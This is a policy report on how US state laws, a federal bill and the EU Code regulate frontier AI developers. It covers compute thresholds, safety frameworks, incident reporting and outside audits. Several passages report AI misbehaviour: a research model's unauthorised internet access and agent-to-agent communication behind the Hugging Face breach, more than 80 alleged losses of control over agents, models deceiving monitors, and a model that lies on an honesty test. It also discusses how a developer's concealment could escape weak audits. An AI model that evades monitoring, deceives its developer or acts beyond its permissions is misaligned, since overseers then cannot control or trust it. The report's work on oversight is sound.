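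Developers have since found other ways to improve models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold then under debate in California. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI estimated from test scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could have been above or below the US threshold. GPT-5 may well have been below it.

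*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing an existing model can cut the training compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could therefore approach the abilities of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations by using 3 × 10^25. The paper also estimates that letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each question can replace roughly 99 per cent of the training compute, although each answer then costs far more.

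How distillation affects coverage depends on who does it. If OpenAI distils its own frontier model, the company is still a frontier developer and its framework still applies to the original, but the distilled model doesn't need a transparency report. If a different company distils the model and never trains anything above 10^26 operations itself, it has no duties under any of the US laws. New York's original text would have covered some distilled models.

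The total also depends on what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate artificial training text and 8 × 10^25 to train on it. The model exceeds the US threshold only if both count. The FRONTIER Act does not mention artificial data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs that a developer restarts and models that keep learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in Illinois but not in California.

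### Sudden jumps and corporate groups

A developer's legal duties begin all at once when it crosses a revenue threshold, even though risk rises gradually. If the research laboratory's 36-month revenue had grown to $49 million, one more contract worth $2 million would make it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, retain an auditor and file a disclosure statement. A company in that position might turn down or delay the contract, with no benefit to the public.

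The 36-month window reduces the effect of one unusual year, but it also responds slowly to new spending. A new laboratory spending $80 million a month would need 13 months to reach $1 billion. It could finish a training run of 10^26 operations well before then.

Counting affiliates stops a large company from putting its AI work in a small subsidiary to avoid the rules. Suppose the industrial giant buys a laboratory with $20 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The two together are a large developer, even though the laboratory has too little revenue to qualify by itself.

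The FRONTIER Act may not count a large company together with a laboratory it owns. The Act defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Under a literal reading, the company would be an affiliate if it owned the laboratory through a holding company but not if it owned the shares itself. US securities rules normally cover both direct and indirect control, so this looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it with a few words.

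In California, the concern is that the rules may define a developer's corporate group too broadly. A developer's affiliates could include major investors, according to the law firm Steptoe. A start-up with hardly any sales could then count as a large developer if a technology giant bought a big enough stake in it. That would depend on whether the investor controls the start-up, which can be hard to tell when the investor also supplies its computing power.

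### Developers who modify another firm's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples, rather than train one from scratch. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this can increase risk by improving the model's abilities or by weakening the safeguards that the original developer built in. The amount of compute used is a particularly poor guide to the second risk, because removing a safeguard can take very little.

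The FRONTIER Act is unclear about companies that fine-tune another developer's model. Its count of a model's compute includes the original run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A ten-person company might download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and use another 10^22 to improve the model's answers about tax law. If the original run counts towards the company's total, the company has trained a frontier model and owes transparency and incident reports. If only its own work counts, its total is one ten-thousandth of the threshold. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide to California's law, advises companies to list every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative compute, which suggests that the question is open there too.

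SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a clearer rule. It counted a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This would have exempted the tax company, but also a company that cheaply removed a model's safeguards, so a compute rule alone can't determine whom the rules should cover.

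Williams and colleagues would start with duties on the original developer, such as limiting which modifications customers can make, and add direct duties for modifiers only if serious risks remain. This approach protects small companies and works reasonably well when customers use a model through its developer's servers. It works much less well for open-weight models, because the original developer loses control once someone downloads the parameters. The EU's AI Office expects its rules to cover very few companies that modify other firms' models.

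### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

Congress might want this because, if 200 models exceeded the threshold as Epoch AI projects, an office designed to watch a handful would have to spread its staff thinly or raise the threshold. The one-way rule also gives smaller developers some certainty, since a company planning a model of 5 × 10^25 operations would know that the agency could not bring it under the Act by lowering the threshold.

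The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude those who don't, but it only gives the official the power to exclude more developers. This is a drawback because training methods keep improving. If developers learned to produce today's most dangerous abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

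The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and add other indicators, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. California's rules are less flexible. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions.

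### Regulating companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should target companies rather than models. Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as companies because a bank's loans can become riskier overnight if its controls fail. Regulators can instead approve a drug as a product, since it doesn't become more dangerous after shipping because its maker gets careless.

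Much of the danger they describe lies outside any single model. A spy could steal the research secrets behind a powerful training method, or an employee could sabotage safety systems. A capable agent that knows little biology might become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that knows a lot. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Those experiments would not count towards the compute of a released model. Company spending also changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily.

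If the five invented firms spread their spending evenly over the three years, the sample rule would cover only the research laboratory and the market leader. It would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's revenue test without covering the mid-sized developer.

Bommasani and colleagues had already warned against general measures of company size. OpenAI and Anthropic are small by headcount, while a revenue test can cover an established company that is only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending largely avoids both problems, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The US laws already combine a compute test for coverage with a framework and an audit that deal with how the whole company manages risk.

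They also object, more convincingly, that a $1 billion spending test might miss the next fairly small developer to build a highly influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. But a compute threshold could have missed DeepSeek too, since it is absent from Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 operations. Of the laws compared here, only the EU's allows a regulator to designate such a model on other evidence.

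## How a developer documents its compliance

A large developer first writes a frontier AI framework that covers all its frontier models. It then assesses each new model against the framework, publishes a transparency report when it releases the model, and reports serious incidents. It also has to keep some records for years.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice whose models carry systemic risk write similar documents under different names, first a Safety and Security Framework and then a Model Report for each model. The Code also includes a Model Documentation Form for basic technical facts, such as a model's size, training data and energy use.

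### The frontier AI framework

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Five concern the models' dangers: how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews both before release or extensive internal use, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The other five are technical standards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights (parameters), incident response, and internal governance. New York and Illinois have adopted substantially the same requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

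The FRONTIER Act as introduced lists nine subjects. It does not list internal use separately, though large developers would still send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from internal use. It also has no item on applying safeguards, but a later item refers to "such mitigation", so the drafters probably left out a line by accident.

SB 53 does not specify when a capability becomes dangerous or which safeguard must follow. The EU Code goes further, requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, explain why they consider the risk at a given tier acceptable, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier.

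In the United States, developers publish their frameworks on their websites. In Europe, signatories give the AI Office their full framework and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials therefore see more than American officials do, though the European public may see less than the American public.

A large developer in California must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The wording appears to let a developer loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model that meets only the looser threshold on 2 March, and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March. The FRONTIER Act has the same 30-day period.

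### The risk assessment and the safety case

Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, compares the results with the framework's thresholds and decides which safeguards the model needs. Under the US laws, the developer can keep the full assessment internal, and the public gets a summary.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. They are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". In Illinois and under the federal bill, the agency would have to agree to a different schedule.

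OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, is an example of a published assessment. OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore had to justify the release by its safeguards rather than by arguing that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

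A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. The developer starts with one claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each, so that critics can challenge a specific step. A list of test scores is not a safety case, because readers have to guess why those scores justify the release.

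Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position wants to offer a coding model through its own servers. It claims there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a user will cause a billion-dollar cyberattack with the model in the next year. The table sets out a hypothetical case for that claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 capable groups will try | Accounts banned for hacking, intelligence reports | The developer notices most serious attempts |
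| At most 1 attempt in 2,000 gets past the safeguards | Expert testers failed in all of 6,000 attempts | Attackers are no better than the testers and do not share methods |
| At most 1 successful attack in 10 does $1 billion in damage | Insurers' records of past attacks | Attacks with AI resemble earlier ones |

Multiplying the three figures gives 20 × 1/2,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The second claim takes the most testing. After 6,000 independent failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the testers' true success rate is below about 1 in 2,000. After 300 failures it could rule out only rates above 1 in 100, and the overall figure would be 2 per cent, 20 times the claimed limit.

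The most questionable assumption is that attackers do not share methods. If one group found a way around the safeguards and sold it to the other 19, all 20 attempts could succeed, and the expected number of billion-dollar attacks in the year, calculated the same way, would be two. Another 6,000 tests of the same kind would hardly help. The developer would need different evidence, such as how quickly it notices and closes a new bypass.

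The Model Report that the EU requires is close to a safety case. The signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In the invented example, a trade in bypasses would be one of those conditions. The American transparency reports must summarize the assessments and their results, but they don't have to include an argument connecting them to the decision to release.

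### The transparency report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report is short. It gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions.

A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, as many developers already do. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law lacks testing-disclosure requirements like those in an earlier, stricter bill. A reader may therefore learn that a model passed an evaluation but not how hard the evaluation was.

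Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the federal FRONTIER Act would too. The bill would also let a developer postpone publication when it supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time it supplies the model.

Developers need to know how much they can change a model before they must produce a new report. California largely leaves this to developers, whose own frameworks describe how they decide. The federal bill gives examples of substantial modification, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, and would have the Under Secretary write the criteria within 180 days.

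Signatories must send the EU's Model Report to the AI Office by the time they release the model, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version first. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which gives officials some idea of what the test involved. Signatories provide the Model Documentation Form to the AI Office on request, and companies that build products on the model can get the parts they need.

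### Incident reports

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Illinois uses the same definitions.

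OpenAI probably did not have to report July's Hugging Face breach under this definition. There are no reports of injuries, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The fourth category might apply if the models deceived OpenAI's monitors. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control and for unauthorised access, so under that act OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours. The breach would probably also be reportable under the EU Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and between two and 15 days to report other serious incidents, depending on the harm.

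A shorter deadline helps only if the developer knows about the incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define "discover", which the statute does not. In Illinois and under the federal bill, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under either rule, a company with poor monitoring may owe its report later than a careful one.

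Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI had asked California to close part of this gap by legally requiring monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

Incident reports in California are exempt from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting on 1 January 2027. The equivalent federal reports would start by January 2028, and those in Illinois in 2029.

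### Redactions, records and false statements

A developer in California may redact a published document if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless that would reveal too much, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The FRONTIER Act adds another ground for redaction, the protection of "risk-prevention mechanisms". That could cover much of a framework, which mostly describes how a developer prevents risks. But the developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. For example, a developer might publish a framework that blocks the release of any model that breaks into a certain number of ten test networks, but redact the number. A federal official could look it up in the unredacted copy, while a Californian official would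 have to get it from the company.

SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the redacted material. It does not require developers to keep the evaluation logs behind a published summary, although an investigator would need them to check whether the summary was fair. The EU Code's broader rule requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

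The laws also treat false statements differently. SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The federal ban would cover only statements in transparency reports that the developer knew were inaccurate or misleading.

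California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes a false report breaks the law but can't be fined under it. New York and Illinois allow penalties of $3 million for repeat violations. The FRONTIER Act would apply to frontier developers of every size and count each day as a separate violation, so a false report left online for 90 days could cost $90 million. The EU can fine a provider that gives officials misleading information up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million.

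### California's first year

Most of the public evidence about SB 53's first year comes from the companies, their critics and a lawsuit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this. It argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

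The leading companies published frameworks. Anthropic wrote a new one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the law took effect. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had safety frameworks, and OpenAI published a governance framework in May. The frameworks varied greatly in detail, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that has accused several of these companies of breaking their own rules.

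The first allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, once a model reached High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators found the original wording clear.

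Google's dispute was about what counts as a new model. On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations if performance increases materially. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

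Fortune reported in July that experts were again questioning, after the Hugging Face breach, whether OpenAI had put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for large-scale internal use. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, but the unfair-competition law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

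The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

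The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The 80 incidents are some of the most useful evidence of this kind, but if the Attorney General's account is right, the state had to use subpoenas to learn about them and even then got little detail. Many of them probably fell below the law's reporting threshold, so OpenAI could have withheld them without breaking SB 53's reporting rules.

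Governor Gavin Newsom had already ordered state agencies in September to recommend a wider definition that covers "loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out two days after the lawsuit. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Under the recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would also set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to pass these changes.

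### Vague promises and minimum content

SB 53 gives large developers a reason to write vague frameworks. They can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, and a vague promise is much harder to break than a precise one.

Gallagher's best example is Anthropic, whose voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had detailed commitments. To comply with the new law, the company instead used a separate compliance framework, which sets out tiers of risk but doesn't commit the company to particular safeguards. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that framework would probably find that it had complied.

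The example is not conclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy, dropping its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 had not made that policy binding, so competition may explain the change better than fear of a fine. SB 53 may also apply to the voluntary policy indirectly, because a company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

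Minimum-content rules would reduce vagueness. SB 53 lists topics, and a developer can cover thresholds by writing that it "evaluates models for dangerous cyber capabilities and applies appropriate safeguards". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could require the developer to name the test, the score that triggers action, the safeguard that follows and the person who decides. The developer might then have to write that if a model breaks into three of ten test networks, the chief security officer will block its release until outside testers have tried and failed to bypass its safeguards.

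In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could see the discrepancy because the framework set a numerical limit.

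Detailed rules can go out of date quickly, so Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of detail as a possible strength. An agency could partly address this problem by requiring every developer to name a test and a threshold, but letting each developer choose its own.

The developer could still choose an easy test, set a high threshold or interpret the results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. More precise wording could increase that pressure, because a company that can no longer dispute what its promise means has more to gain from a favourable test result.

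## What an outside audit checks and how much it can establish

A developer that writes its own framework, runs its own tests and interprets the results can judge itself too leniently at each step. An outside auditor can check whether the developer kept its promises (a compliance audit) or judge whether keeping them would make its models safe enough (an adequacy assessment).

### Compliance and adequacy

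Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the annual audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large developer if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. This includes whether the developer followed its framework, whether the framework addresses all ten required topics, whether the transparency reports are complete, and whether the developer made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the audit does not cover it directly.

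New York's legislators considered a similar clause for the RAISE Act but dropped it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the audit requirement among the features that set the Illinois law apart.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the compliance auditor would check only whether a large developer followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO, which would continuously assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards and report at least every six months.

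A company could pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy assessment. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can break into ten simulated company networks, spending up to $50 on computing per attempt, and to withhold any model that breaks into three or more. A new model breaks into two, so the chief security officer signs the release form and the company releases the model. A compliance auditor checks the logs and the signature and finds that the developer kept its promise. An independent verification organization (IVO) then repeats the test with $500 per attempt, which a criminal group could easily afford, and the model breaks into seven networks. The developer fails the adequacy assessment because its test was too weak.

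Conversely, if the framework called for two signatures and the company obtained only one, the compliance auditor should record a deviation, even if the model couldn't break into any of the networks no matter how much was spent on the attempt.

An Illinois auditor could do little about the $50 test. The Act lets developers define their own thresholds, and the auditor's recommendations concern how to ensure compliance, not how to set better thresholds. But if the company had announced that its model could not break into well-defended networks, and its own larger tests showed that it could, the auditor would have to consider whether the announcement violated the ban on misleading statements.

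### How an audit proceeds

An auditor first has to decide what the audit will cover, because a developer has a public product, cheaper versions, versions for particular customers, and research models that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a wrong picture of the company. The public chatbot may have strong safeguards while a customised version has weak ones. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm when other software uses it to carry out a long series of actions. A company can also protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed, and a thief could then run the model with no safeguards. The paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

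The auditor and the developer then have to agree on what the auditor can access. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The FRONTIER Act would also give the auditor access to personnel and systems, which matters because the Illinois wording does not clearly let an auditor question staff or run tests on a model.

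Under both texts, the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to compare thousands of log entries with a summary or to defend a finding months later. The federal bill would give IVOs a stronger position by requiring developers to tailor their security rules narrowly and IVOs to describe any material limit on their access in their reports. A compliance auditor would only have to describe the information it reviewed, not what the developer withheld.

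Once access is settled, the auditor reads the records and looks for discrepancies between them. In the example, the records would include the framework, the test logs, the release form and the messages in which staff discussed the release. If the logs show 14 attempts and the chief security officer's summary lists 10, someone may have left out four successes. Interviews can help explain the difference. An engineer might say that four attempts crashed, or that a manager asked for new runs after seeing the first results. The auditor can also ask whether the chief security officer has ever blocked a release and what happened next.

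The auditor may also test the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading developers in the forum, sets out several approaches. An auditor can rerun the developer's tests, which may expose software errors or results that change with small differences in wording. An auditor can also review the design of the tests, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles, but this won't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Other options are to trace the developer's whole argument from the results to the decision to release, or to use the auditor's own methods, such as raising the budget for each attempt to $500.

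Finally, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", the standard in both the Illinois Act and the federal bill. The report must describe material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Illinois Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

Neither text gives the developer a formal right of reply to a compliance audit, but the auditor has to explain the reasons for any deviation and would presumably ask the developer for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

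The FRONTIER Act sets a timetable for replies to an adequacy assessment. If the IVO delivered its report to the developer and the Under Secretary on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe its corrective actions. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether they were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send that opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

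In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act also entitles state officials to only a redacted copy, so they may not be able to see the evidence behind a finding.

### Models used only inside the company

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a strong argument for auditing models that a company never releases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards and did not intend to release. An auditor who examined only released models would have missed that model.

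An audit of OpenAI's procedures might have found weaknesses before the breach. One team noticed unauthorised internet access and communication between AI agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. A monitoring tool had raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An auditor who read the alert records and interviewed those staff could have asked who had authority to stop a test and what information reached them.

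An annual or even six-monthly audit could easily have missed the whole episode while it was happening, though, because less than two months passed between the team's observation in late May and the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to uncover the breach. A periodic audit is better suited to testing a company's alert procedures in advance or establishing afterwards why they failed.

Illinois requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, so the annual audit covers them too. The FRONTIER Act would expressly include internal use in the IVO's assessment, but the Act's compliance audit might cover less because the federal framework does not list internal use as a separate item.

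### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, with safety filters on or off; selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Practice that differs from the paperwork; undisclosed models; any concealment |
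| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; safety cases; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
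| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the example of the ten networks, an AAL-1 auditor would run its own hacking tests and largely accept the company's statement that its logs were complete. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the tested model was the one customers were using. An AAL-3 auditor could follow the release decision as managers made it. An AAL-4 auditor would assume the company might be trying to deceive it and would look for evidence the company could not have forged.

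The two lower levels are therefore much better at finding mistakes than fraud. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-1 as achievable in January 2026 and predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible because they depend on tools and institutions that did not exist in usable form. To rule out a hidden training run, for example, an auditor has to account for a company's computing. If a company had 500,000 H100 chips, a three-month run of 10^26 operations would need only about 32,000 of them, or 6.4 per cent. An auditor whose figures could be wrong by 10 per cent might not notice it.

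AAL-3 would require records that reliably link each model to the computing that produced it. For AAL-4, the chips would also have to supply trustworthy evidence of what they had run. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have tried a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models not in commercial use. Another obstacle is organisational, because a company would have to give outsiders years of authority to examine any system or decision. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

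Neither Illinois nor the federal bill specifies a level. An Illinois auditor limited to documents would find it hard to reach AAL-2, which depends on interviews and direct technical evidence. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO enough access for AAL-2, and the Act's continuous assessment resembles AAL-3 in some respects. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which could also go beyond AAL-2, depending on what the evaluators may see and publish.

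### Outside testing in 2026

Most outside scrutiny of frontier AI still consists of testing models. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary customer's access, worked at the developer's invitation, and made a one-time assessment. They seldom examined how a company was managed. One exception was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

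Some evaluators now have better access. METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, have had access to the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A reasoning trace is a record of the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Evaluators can check it for signs that a model is cheating or has recognised that it is being tested.

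AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding three times and averaging 22 steps per attempt, AISI reported. In November AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

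Commercial evaluators do similar work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for Sol to 39 per cent for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. An IVO could use these results to judge whether a developer's safeguards were still adequate for the model's increased abilities, but they would be of little use to a compliance auditor checking whether the company had followed its release procedure.

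The investigation of the Hugging Face breach came closer to an audit. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, were assessing how its models had behaved. The two non-profits published their own report four weeks later. They examined a developer's internal models more closely than most evaluators can, but they did so after a public failure and concentrated on the models' behaviour. A routine audit would also have to cover the many procedures that had not visibly failed.

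Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that carry systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. They can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, since the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces and a version with few safeguards.

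Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have such standards, but specific methods for auditing frontier AI are still developing. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, published a step-by-step guide for outside evaluators, starting with an evaluation's objectives. Auditors have until 2028 to develop comparable guidance for examining a company's decisions and internal controls, with which evaluators have much less experience.

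### Tools, budgets and shortcuts

A model's score depends partly on the software around it, which evaluators call a harness. The harness gives the model tools, stores its notes and lets it retry after a failure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. An evaluator who left out this feature would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

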